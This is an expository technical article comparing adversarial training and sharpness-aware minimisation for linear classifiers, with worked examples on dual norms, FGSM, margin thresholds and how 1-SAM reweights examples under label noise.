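# Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation in linear classification

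## Linear classifiers and two ways of training against the worst case

Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) are two methods of training a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as images into categories. Ordinary training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its weights, until it makes few errors on a collection of labelled examples. Adversarial training aims for few errors even after someone has altered every input slightly, in the most damaging way. SAM aims for few errors even after a similar worst-case change to the weights. Engineers use both methods mainly on deep neural networks, which are hard to analyse exactly. For a linear classifier, the simplest kind, much of the analysis can be done by hand, and it shows that the two methods differ more than their near-identical formulas suggest.

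### The classifier and its loss

A linear classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the products to get the dot product w·x. Its prediction is the sign of w·x, +1 or −1. The inputs with w·x = 0 form the decision boundary, which in two dimensions is a line through the origin. Multiplying w·x by the true label y gives the signed score y w·x, which is positive exactly when the prediction is right.

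Training needs a smoother measure of error than whether a prediction is right or wrong. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−u)) and the exponential loss is e^(−u), where u is the signed score. Both decrease as u increases but never reach zero, and they are nearly equal when u is large. Gradient descent lowers the average loss L(w) over the n training examples by repeating the step w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size and the gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction of steepest increase.

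Data are separable when some linear classifier labels every training example correctly. The loss then has no minimum at any finite w. If w separates the data, 2w makes the same predictions with a lower loss, so gradient descent keeps lengthening w forever. Only the direction of w affects the predictions, and usually many directions separate the data. An optimiser's tendency to favour a particular one is its implicit bias. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training example, although the loss has no term for that distance. Convergence is very slow. For almost every data set, the remaining error in direction shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, while the loss itself falls like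 1/t.

### Norms, dual norms and margins

"Far" and "small" depend on the norm, a rule for measuring the size of a vector. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. In the plane, the changes of size at most ε fill a diamond under ℓ1, a disc under ℓ2 and a square under ℓ∞.

If an adversary may add any δ from one of these shapes to an input, the score w·x shifts by w·δ, and the largest possible shift is ε times the dual norm of w. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) defines the dual norm as the largest value of w·δ over all δ of size at most 1. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is dual to itself.

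Let w = (3, −4). Over the square, the adversary shifts the score most by moving to the corner (ε, −ε), which gives 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, and 7 is the ℓ1 norm of w. Over the disc, the best move is in the direction of w, which gives 5ε. Over the diamond, the best move is entirely along the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, which gives 4ε. The input x = (2, 1) with label +1 has score 6 − 4 = 2, so the adversary must shift the score by 2 to reach the boundary, and the distance to the boundary is 2 divided by the dual norm of w.

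| Norm limiting the change | Allowed changes | Largest shift in the score | Distance from (2, 1) to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | square | 7ε | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| ℓ2 | disc | 5ε | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| ℓ1 | diamond | 4ε | 2/4 = 0.50 |

With ε = 0.3 the adversary can flip this prediction under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ2, so a claim of robustness needs to specify the norm. The choice of norm also visibly affects how an image is altered. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) illustrates that the worst ℓ∞ change spreads over all the pixels, while the worst change under a norm close to ℓ1 concentrates on a few. The paper also shows that, for a linear classifier whose weights point in a random direction, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ noise must be larger than the worst-case change by a factor of order √d to have a fixed chance of altering the label, where √d is 28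 for a 784-pixel image.

The margin of a classifier is the distance, in a stated norm, from its boundary to the nearest training example. Adversarial training calls for a second version of the idea. Replace each training example with every input the adversary could turn it into, so that under ℓ∞ each point in the plane swells into a square of side 2ε. The robust max-margin classifier is the one with the largest ℓ2 margin on this enlarged data set, provided some linear classifier still separates it. (Two norms are at work here: ℓ∞ limits the adversary and ℓ2 measures the margin.)

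Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, use a two-point data set on which the max-margin and robust classifiers differ. The points are (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both with label +1, and ε is 1/4. The max-margin classifier has w in the direction (2, 1), with a margin of about 0.56. When each point is replaced by the square of its possible perturbations, the closest corner to the origin is (1/4, 0), so the robust classifier has w in the direction (1, 0), with a margin of 1/4. The adversary can reduce the second coordinate of the first example to zero, and the robust classifier gives that coordinate no weight.

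### Changing the inputs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for inputs with tiny, deliberately chosen changes that make a classifier fail. They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found adversarial examples for every network they studied and for linear classifiers too. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, an average distortion of 0.062 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 reduced one linear classifier's accuracy on its training set to zero, compared with 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers.

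Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. The prevailing guess had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. The argument applies the ℓ∞ calculation above in many dimensions. If the weights have average magnitude m, changing each of d coordinates by ε can shift the score by εmd, which grows with d even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. With 784 pixels, ε = 0.1 and m = 0.1, the shift is 7.84.

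The same reasoning gave them a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ loss)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves each coordinate of the input by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear classifier, that direction is −y times the sign of the coordinate's weight, so FGSM reaches the corner of the allowed box where the loss is highest. A logistic-regression model that classified 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised to 99%.

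Because one gradient is enough to make an adversarial example, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new ones throughout training. They minimised the average of the loss on the original inputs and the loss on FGSM inputs. For one type of neural network on MNIST, error on FGSM inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They were at least as interested in ordinary test error, which in one comparison fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. Adversarial training began partly as a way to improve performance on unaltered data, which was also the purpose of SAM when it appeared six years later.

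In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made security the main goal. They dropped the mixture of clean and adversarial losses and wrote adversarial training as a single min-max problem. Such problems have a long history in robust optimisation, going back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The inner problem is to find the worst permitted change to each input, and the outer problem is to find the weights that do best against those changes. If the resulting loss is small enough, no permitted change to those inputs fools the classifier, whatever method an attacker uses.

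They used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner problem. PGD repeatedly takes a small step α sign(∇ₓ loss) and moves the result back into the allowed region if it has left. On a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so several steps can find an input with a higher loss than FGSM finds. The signs of the gradient never change on a linear classifier, so PGD ends at the same corner that FGSM reaches in one step.

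Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly whatever change of size at most ε the adversary makes. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports both measures for deep networks tested with AutoAttack, a strong suite of attacks, under an ℓ2 limit of 32/255. Standard training gave 76.0% clean and 3.4% robust accuracy, and adversarial training with ℓ2 changes gave 64.2% and 57.5%. SAM, which never alters an input, gave 78.7% and 25.4%. Nobody designed SAM to resist attacks on inputs, so its gain in robust accuracy over standard training is a good reason to study it alongside adversarial training.

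### Changing the weights

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) wanted networks that generalise better, meaning that they make fewer errors on new, unaltered data. A large network can fit its training set in many ways, and earlier work had linked good generalisation to flat minima, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Foret and colleagues measure sharpness, the opposite of flatness, as the largest rise in the loss within a distance ρ of w. Feng and Paudice use another common measure, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

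SAM minimises the highest loss within distance ρ of w. Finding that highest loss exactly is impractical in a deep network, so the algorithm approximates it with one step uphill:

1. Compute the gradient ∇L(w) and set v = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖₂, a change of length ρ in the direction of steepest increase.
2. Compute the gradient again at w + v, and apply it to the original weights: w ← w − η∇L(w + v).

Each update therefore requires two gradient computations instead of one. Foret and colleagues found that ρ = 0.05 was a solid default. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, SAM cut the test error of one standard image network from 18.8% to 16.5%. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) analyses both the usual version of SAM and an ℓ∞ version. The ℓ∞ version sets v = ρ sign(∇L(w)), which is FGSM applied to the weights.

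The effect of SAM depends a good deal on how many examples share a weight change v. Full-batch SAM computes one v for the whole training set, while 1-SAM computes a separate v for each example. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) describes 1-SAM as the version with the largest gains in practice. Common implementations fall between the two. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2025) explains that when training runs on several processors, each usually computes v from its own share of the data to reduce communication.

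Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, compared the options on image networks. Using one v per 128 examples improved generalisation substantially, while full-batch SAM and random weight changes did not. The original justification for SAM, a mathematical bound on the error on new data, gives no reason to expect these results. The bound starts from random weight changes, and extending it to worst-case changes only loosens it.

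### The two objectives side by side

For a linear classifier, with ℓ for the loss as a function of the signed score, the objectives are:

- Adversarial training: minimise over w the average over i of max{ ℓ(yᵢ w·(xᵢ + δᵢ)) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε }.
- Full-batch SAM: minimise over w max{ the average over i of ℓ(yᵢ (w + v)·xᵢ) : ‖v‖ ≤ ρ }.
- 1-SAM: minimise over w the average over i of max{ ℓ(yᵢ (w + vᵢ)·xᵢ) : ‖vᵢ‖ ≤ ρ }.

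Adversarial training computes a separate worst-case perturbation for each example, so 1-SAM is its closest counterpart. In a dot product, w and x are interchangeable. Changing the input by δ adds w·δ to the score, and changing the weights by v adds v·x. But training controls w and not x. The worst input change shifts the score in proportion to the dual norm of w, while for a single example the shift from the worst weight change depends only on x.

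The two limits also have different units. ε is measured in the units of the inputs, such as pixel brightness, and ρ is a distance between weight vectors. On separable data, w grows without bound during training, so a fixed ρ becomes an ever smaller fraction of its length, while a fixed ε still allows the same change to the inputs.

### Why the linear case

When a deep network withstands an attack, it can be hard to tell whether the network is robust or the attack was too weak to find the harmful input. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is encouraging, though they accepted that gradient methods might miss rare, much worse inputs.

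SAM has a similar gap between its objective and its algorithm. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the usual single uphill step with 100 steps, and for one normally trained network the longer search found a rise in loss up to ten times as large. Yet training SAM with ten steps instead of one, which solves the stated objective more accurately, did not noticeably improve test error. This makes it hard to attribute SAM's success to that objective alone.

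Most of this uncertainty goes away in a linear classifier. The worst input change has an exact formula, so, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, the more elaborate attacks from deep learning don't improve on FGSM. The adversarial training problem is also convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. For SAM, the uphill step finds the inner maximum exactly in the 1-SAM form, but only approximates it when many examples share one v.

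A diagonal linear network restores some of the depth that a linear classifier lacks, and it can still be analysed mathematically. It is a linear classifier whose weight vector is the coordinate-by-coordinate product of several trained vectors. With two vectors, a and b, the weight on coordinate j is aⱼbⱼ. Its predictions are still linear in the input, so the formula for the worst input change still holds. However, SAM now perturbs a and b separately, and the effect of changing aⱼ depends on the current size of bⱼ.

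## Adversarial training of a linear classifier

Adversarial training requires finding the worst change to every example, and in a deep network this search takes most of the computation. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst change directly, so adversarial training becomes an ordinary minimisation over w.

### The worst change to one input

Take an example x with label y, and let the adversary add any δ of size at most ε. The signed score becomes

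y w·(x + δ) = y w·x + y w·δ.

The first term does not involve δ, so the adversary only has to make y w·δ as negative as possible. Write ‖w‖∗ for the dual norm of w, so that the largest value of w·δ is ε‖w‖∗. Whenever δ is an allowed change, so is −δ, so the lowest value of y w·δ is −ε‖w‖∗ for either label. The loss rises as the score falls, which gives

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(y w·(x + δ)) = ℓ(y w·x − ε‖w‖∗).

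Under ℓ∞, the same result can be derived one coordinate at a time. Each δⱼ can take any value between −ε and ε, and contributes y wⱼδⱼ to the score. The lowest contribution is −ε|wⱼ|, at δⱼ = −εy sign(wⱼ). Since each δⱼ can be chosen independently, the worst change is δ = −εy sign(w), which lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁.

FGSM computes exactly this vector. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is ℓ′(y w·x) y w, and the slope ℓ′ is negative, so the sign of the gradient is −y sign(w). In a deep network FGSM relies on a linear approximation to the loss, but here the score is linear, so PGD's extra steps add nothing.

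For the logistic loss, adversarial training under ℓ∞ therefore minimises the average over the examples of

ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)).

Many experiments add a constant b to w·x. The adversary cannot change b, so the derivation still holds. ‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever a weight is zero. Feng and Paudice take its slope to be zero there, which matches the convention in PyTorch, a common software library.

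The worst change δ does not depend on x. Every example labelled +1 gets the same δ and every example labelled −1 gets its negative, so the attack shifts the two classes towards each other without changing their shapes. Because δ depends on w, training has to update the attack as the weights change. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) note in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that recomputing the attack before each gradient step is equivalent to gradient descent on the closed-form loss.

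Updating the attack less often can prevent adversarial training from converging. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues studied a procedure that attacks the data, fully refits the classifier to the attacked data, and repeats. Suppose one coordinate averages 0.1 for label +1 and −0.1 for label −1, and ε is 0.25. If its weight is positive, the attack moves the averages to −0.15 and 0.15, and the refitted weight cannot be positive. If the new weight is negative, the next attack moves them to 0.35 and −0.35, and the refitted weight becomes positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that with enough such coordinates the procedure need not converge. Minimising the closed-form loss gives these coordinates zero weight.

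### How small changes add up

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01 and ε is 1/255, one brightness level in an 8-bit image, the worst change shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9. A logistic model that gave the correct label a score of 3, or a probability of 95%, now gives it a score of −2.9, or a probability of 5%.

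The changes add up because the adversary matches each one to the sign of its weight. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is about 0.015. Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. A deep network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained with random changes of ±ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM inputs, compared with 89.4% for one trained without noise.

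In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected to the argument from high dimension, because the clean score w·x can also grow with the number of dimensions. If weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the ratio of the attack's effect to the clean score stays constant. They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about 50 times as many inputs. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel for both.

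They also constructed a problem in which high dimension does no harm. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is either all black or all white. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel in the right half equal weight. An adversary must turn all 5,000 pixels in the right half mid-grey, a change of 0.5 in each, to reach the classifier's boundary. A person would also call the resulting image halfway between the classes.

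The objection seems right but incomplete. An example's ℓ∞ distance from the boundary is its clean score divided by ‖w‖₁, and adding interpolated pixels increases both. Higher dimension reduces this distance when the additional coordinates increase ‖w‖₁ proportionally more than the clean score, as when training gives small weights to thousands of pixels that are barely predictive of the label.

### Threes and sevens

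Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to attack a logistic regression trained to distinguish 3s from 7s, which raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. They set ε = 0.25 on pixels between 0 and 1. This would be a large change to a photograph, but they argued that MNIST pixels are nearly all "ink" or "no ink", so a person can still read the altered digits. FGSM is exact for a linear model, so no attack with the same ε could raise this model's error above 99%.

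Goodfellow and colleagues thought that a person would not readily connect the pattern of the attack with 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin disagreed, pointing out that the weights behind the pattern look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. The attack uses only the signs of the weights, which hides the resemblance because a pixel in the empty border with a weight of almost zero changes by as much as a pixel in the middle of a stroke.

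Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, returned to the experiment to see how much of the 99% was due to training. They tried both adversarial training with FGSM and weight decay, which adds λ times a norm of w to the average loss. In one run they started from the difference between the average digits and used a mild ℓ2 penalty.

| Training | Clean error | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 |
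|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 1.6% | 99% |
| Average-digit start, ℓ2 weight decay, λ = 0.05 | 4% | 59% |
| ℓ2 weight decay from scratch, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| ℓ1 weight decay from scratch, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| FGSM training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

So a linear classifier's error rate under attack can be far below 99%, although every improvement in the table reduces clean accuracy. FGSM training does best against the attack it trains on. Galloway and colleagues then tried a different attack on the FGSM-trained classifier. They set a few pixels with the most extreme weights to 1, and the classifier soon did no better than chance. The ordinarily trained model resisted that attack well, and the model with the average-digit start resisted both attacks reasonably well.

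This trade-off comes from the choice of norm. Training against ℓ∞ changes penalises the sum of the absolute weights, and a classifier can lower that sum by relying on large weights for a few informative pixels. An adversary who may change only a few pixels, but each by a lot, benefits from those large weights.

### A penalty inside the loss

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which minimises

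average of ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)) + λ‖w‖₁.

In adversarial training, the norm is inside the logarithm and the exponential. Differentiating the adversarial loss of one example with respect to ‖w‖₁ gives εp, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label after the attack. If the attacked score is 0, p is 0.5 and the penalty has half its full strength. At an attacked score of 5, p is 0.007, and at 10 it is 0.00005. The penalty is therefore weak for examples that the model still classifies confidently under attack, while weight decay applies the same λ however well the model classifies.

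Goodfellow and colleagues considered this the most important difference between the two methods, so they called weight decay the more "worst case" one. They expected the gap to widen in larger models. With more than two classes, weight decay treats each class's output as if the adversary could attack it independently, but usually no single change to the input is the worst for all of them. In a deep network trained on MNIST, an ℓ1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too large and left training error above 5%, while smaller coefficients brought no benefit. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well on the same kind of network.

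That test was brief, and *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) reports a milder result from a small image network trained with ℓ2 weight decay. Raising the weight decay coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.1 reduced test error from 1.6% to 1.2% and made the network somewhat less vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Galloway and colleagues describe the difference between adversarial training and weight decay geometrically under ℓ2. The signed score is ‖w‖₂ times the signed distance to the boundary. Adversarial training subtracts ε from every signed distance, as if each example had moved towards the boundary. Weight decay doesn't shift the distances but keeps ‖w‖₂ small, so the loss flattens more gradually with distance and correctly classified examples keep some influence on training.

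The adversarial loss that Goodfellow and colleagues printed contains a sign error. With ζ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), their formula is ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)). For y = +1 this is right. For y = −1 it becomes ζ(w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁), in which the attack lowers the loss. The correct expression for both labels is

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

Suppose ε‖w‖₁ is 2.5 and an image of a 7, labelled −1, has w·x + b = −2. Its clean loss is 0.13. The correct loss under attack is 0.97, but the printed formula gives 0.01. Galloway and colleagues point out that the error in the formula comes from writing the sign of the gradient as −sign(w), which leaves out y. This error cannot have affected the reported attack, because an attack that made one of the two digits easier to classify could not have produced a 99% error rate overall.

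Galloway and colleagues also dispute that the penalty fades in practice. When they trained on 3s and 7s with ε = 0.25, most examples spent much of training in the nearly linear part of the loss, where p is close to 1 and the penalty behaves like weight decay with λ = ε. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that fading was not guaranteed and that adversarial training would worsen underfitting. Whether the penalty fades on the training set depends on whether ε is smaller than the margin.

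### The threshold at the margin

Let γ be the largest margin that any linear classifier achieves on the training set, measured in the adversary's norm. Li and colleagues proved that adversarial training with the exponential loss behaves qualitatively differently once ε exceeds γ.

If ε < γ, scaling the weights of the classifier with margin γ so that ‖w‖∗ = a makes every attacked score at least a(γ − ε). As a grows, these scores grow and the loss approaches zero, but no finite w makes it exactly zero. The loss therefore has no minimiser, just as in ordinary training on separable data, and the penalty fades completely. Only the direction of w converges, and under gradient descent its limit is the direction of the robust max-margin classifier.

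If ε is above γ, then for any w at least one example has an attacked score of −(ε − γ)‖w‖∗ or lower. Lengthening w now makes that example's loss grow without limit, so the best w is finite. Li and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 adds that this minimiser is unique and that it also solves a problem with an explicit penalty:

minimise the average of exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ) + λ‖w‖∗, for some λ > 0 that depends on ε.

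The proposition has "argmax" where it should have "argmin". Uniqueness can also fail under ℓ∞. If two coordinates are copies of each other, shifting weight from one to the other can leave every score and ‖w‖₁ unchanged, so there can be several minimisers.

The equivalence depends on a convenient property of the exponential. An attack multiplies every example's loss by the same factor, exp(ε‖w‖∗), so the logarithm of the adversarial loss is

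ln L(w) + ε‖w‖∗,

where L(w) is the clean exponential loss. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying through by L gives the condition for the penalised problem, with λ equal to ε times the clean loss at the solution. The appendix to Li and colleagues' paper has the attacked loss in place of the clean loss, which makes λ too large by the common factor.

A one-dimensional example with two points shows the whole range of behaviour. Both points have label +1 and lie at x = 0.2 and x = 1, so γ is 0.2.

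| ε | Attacked scores for w > 0 | Best w under the exponential loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1w and 0.9w | none: the loss keeps falling as w grows |
| 0.3 | −0.1w and 0.7w | about 2.43 |
| 0.7 | −0.5w and 0.3w | 0 |

At ε = 0.3 the clean loss at the solution is 0.351, so λ is 0.3 × 0.351 ≈ 0.105, and minimising the clean loss plus 0.105|w| does give w ≈ 2.43. Once ε reaches 0.6, the average of the two points, the best w is zero, so the classifier's output no longer depends on its input.

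Li and colleagues remark that their analysis extends to the logistic loss. The threshold still holds, by the same argument about attacked scores, but the exact match with a norm penalty does not hold in general, because the attack raises the logistic loss by a different factor for each example and so changes the examples' relative influence on w.

The threshold helps explain the disagreement about fading. Galloway and colleagues saw the weights shrink and the training loss rise at ε = 0.25, as expected if that ε exceeds the ℓ∞ margin of the 3s and 7s. Training failed altogether at ε = 0.5, where an adversary can turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier, whatever its capacity, could be robust to that, although Galloway and colleagues attributed the failure to the linear model's limited capacity.

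They also worry that a large ε could train the model to score wrong answers above right ones, but the exact objective does not reward this. Setting all the weights to zero gives an average loss of ln 2, and since the logistic loss is convex, any w with a negative average signed score has a higher average loss.

### One budget for all the examples

The link between robustness and norm penalties predates work on adversarial examples in deep networks. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved an exact version of this link for the support vector machine. This linear classifier uses the hinge loss max(1 − u, 0), where u is the signed score. A standard form of the support vector machine minimises the total hinge loss plus c‖w‖∗.

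Their adversary has a single budget c for the whole training set, so the sizes of all its changes must add up to at most c. For data that no linear classifier separates, the worst total hinge loss under this adversary equals the clean total plus c‖w‖∗ for every w. This is because some example is always on the wrong side of the boundary, where the hinge loss has slope 1. Using the whole budget on that example raises the total loss by c‖w‖∗. No other division of the budget can raise it further, because the slope is never steeper than 1.

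The argument can fail on separable data because the adversary may have no misclassified example to use the budget on. For the earlier points 0.2 and 1, with w = 10 and c = 0.1, the scores are 2 and 10. Using the whole budget on the nearer point lowers its score to 1, where the hinge loss is still zero, but the penalty c‖w‖∗ is 1. The penalised loss is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

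Adversarial training gives every example its own perturbation budget of ε. With the hinge loss, the penalty ε‖w‖∗ again goes inside the loss and applies in full to each example whose clean score is below 1. With 10,000 such examples, the total penalty is 10,000ε‖w‖∗, so an ε that is modest for one input can regularise the classifier very strongly. Xu and colleagues called this kind of protection overly conservative and cited evidence that ordinary norm penalties often perform better when the disturbances are more like noise than an attack. Their criticism is fair if the aim is to cope with measurement error, but a budget for each example more accurately describes the threat from someone who can tamper with every input separately.

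A norm of w does not capture the penalty for a classifier with a curved boundary. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on earlier work that connects adversarial training for two classes to a regularisation problem without assuming a linear classifier. The penalty in that problem is a generalised measure of the length of the decision boundary.

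## Sharpness-aware minimisation of a linear classifier

The worst input change lowers each signed score by ε‖w‖∗, and the effect of the worst weight change has an equally simple formula.

### The worst change to the weights

1-SAM gives each example its own weight change v, with ℓ2 length at most ρ. The signed score becomes

y (w + v)·x = y w·x + y v·x.

The second term is lowest when v points directly against yx, at v = −ρy x/‖x‖₂, where it equals −ρ‖x‖₂. The worst-case loss is therefore

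ℓ(y w·x − ρ‖x‖₂),

a formula that Andriushchenko and Flammarion also give. If ℓ∞ limits the weight change instead, the score falls by ρ‖x‖₁, again by the dual-norm rule.

SAM's single uphill step finds this v exactly, because the gradient of one example's loss with respect to w is a negative multiple of yx. SAM also ignores any change in v as w changes. Foret and colleagues left out the corresponding terms to save computation, and in a first test on deep networks, including them gave slightly worse results. In a linear classifier v does not depend on w, so those terms are zero and 1-SAM is exact gradient descent on the formula above.

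A linear classifier with weights w = (1, 1) gives the input x = (1, 2), labelled +1, a clean score of 3. The worst input change within an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.5 turns x into (0.5, 1.5) and lowers the score to 2. If the weights change instead, the worst change within an ℓ2 limit of ρ = 0.5 turns w into about (0.78, 0.55) and lowers the clean score to about 1.88.

| Weights | Input | Clean score | After worst input change | After worst weight change |
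|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 1.88 |
| (10, 10) | (1, 2) | 30 | 20 | 28.88 |
| (1, 1) | (10, 20) | 30 | 29 | 18.82 |

Multiplying w by 10 makes the effect of the input attack ten times as large and leaves the effect of the weight change at 1.12. Multiplying x by 10 instead makes the effect of the weight change ten times as large and leaves that of the input attack unchanged.

On separable data, a separating w with a large enough norm therefore makes every score much larger than ρ‖x‖₂. The 1-SAM loss can then approach zero for every ρ, whereas the adversarial training loss can do so only for ρ below a threshold.

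The gradients also differ in that, under ℓ∞, the gradient step for adversarial training includes a term that pushes every nonzero weight towards zero. In 1-SAM, each example pushes w along yx, as in ordinary training, but with a different strength. If all inputs have the same length, 1-SAM is ordinary training with a shifted loss curve, so each example needs a score higher by ρ‖x‖₂ to reach the same loss.

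The formula also implies that, when each example has its own v, two weight vectors that give the training examples the same scores are equally sharp, even if they give new inputs different scores. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that this kind of sharpness cannot identify which minimisers of the training loss will generalise well. Their argument works for the logistic loss because its minimisers, where they exist, all give the training examples the same scores. It does not work for the hinge loss, since minimisers can then differ in sharpness. For example, scores of 1 and 10 both have zero hinge loss, but lowering each by 1 raises the loss only for the score of 1.

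### How 1-SAM reweights the examples

With the logistic loss, an example with signed score z pushes w along yx with strength 1/(1 + e^z), which is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. 1-SAM replaces z with z − C, where C = ρ‖x‖₂, and so multiplies the strength by

(1 + e^z) / (1 + e^(z−C)).

Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan prove in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* that this multiplier increases with z whenever C is positive. Among inputs of the same length, the multiplier is therefore largest for the examples that the model already fits best.

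| Signed score z | Ordinary strength | Strength under 1-SAM, C = 1 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 2.51 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 1.46 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 1.03 |

The strength can never exceed 1, so 1-SAM can barely increase it for a badly misclassified example, however long the input. For a well-classified example, 1-SAM can multiply the strength by up to e^C. This difference depends on the upper limit. Under the exponential loss, which has no such limit, the multiplier is e^C at every score, so 1-SAM does not favour any example over another of the same length.

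This matters when some training labels are wrong. Suppose the model has learned the true pattern, so that a correctly labelled example has score 3 and a wrongly labelled one has score −3. In ordinary training, the wrongly labelled example affects the update 20 times as strongly as the correctly labelled one. Under 1-SAM with C = 1, the ratio falls to about 8.

The effect appears in a one-dimensional example where every input is 1 and every true label is +1, but 40% of the training labels are wrong. Gradient descent settles at w = 0.41, where the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.60, which is also the fraction of training labels that are correct. 1-SAM with ρ = 1 puts more weight on the feature, which agrees with most of the labels, and settles at w = 0.73 and a probability of 0.68.

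### Wrong labels and early stopping

Baek and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 1,000 coordinates. The first coordinate is 2 or −2, depending on the true label, and the other 999 contain random noise. They generated 500 training examples, flipped 40% of the labels, and tested on 1,000 correctly labelled examples. Because there are more coordinates than training examples, a linear classifier can use the noise to memorise every wrong label.

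They compared gradient descent with 1-SAM for values of ρ up to 0.18. The best test accuracy during training rose steadily with ρ. The correctly labelled examples also kept their influence for longer, as measured by the ratio of their average gradient length to that of the wrongly labelled examples. At the stated settings, a typical input has length 2.24, so C is at most 0.40 and no example's gradient grows by more than about 50%.

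With those settings, the first step of either method from w = 0 moves w along the average of yx over the training set. By Baek and colleagues' formula for test accuracy, that classifier already labels practically every test input correctly, so 1-SAM has almost no room to improve on it. Yet they report similar curves from that starting point, so the plotted runs may have used noisier inputs than the stated ones. This doesn't affect the lemma, but it makes the size of the gain in this experiment hard to interpret.

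The gain from 1-SAM appears only if training stops early, when test accuracy peaks. At the start, all the examples contribute about equally to the gradient, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of w. As the model learns the true pattern, the correctly labelled examples contribute less and the wrongly labelled ones begin to dominate, though 1-SAM delays this. Once they dominate, the model memorises the wrong labels and test accuracy falls.

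The delay is temporary because the reweighting disappears once the model has fitted every label, right or wrong, with a score well above C. At that point, the multiplier is close to e^C for all inputs of the same length. Moon and colleagues note that in a plain linear classifier SAM ends up in the same ℓ2 max-margin direction as gradient descent, so any advantage has to come earlier in training.

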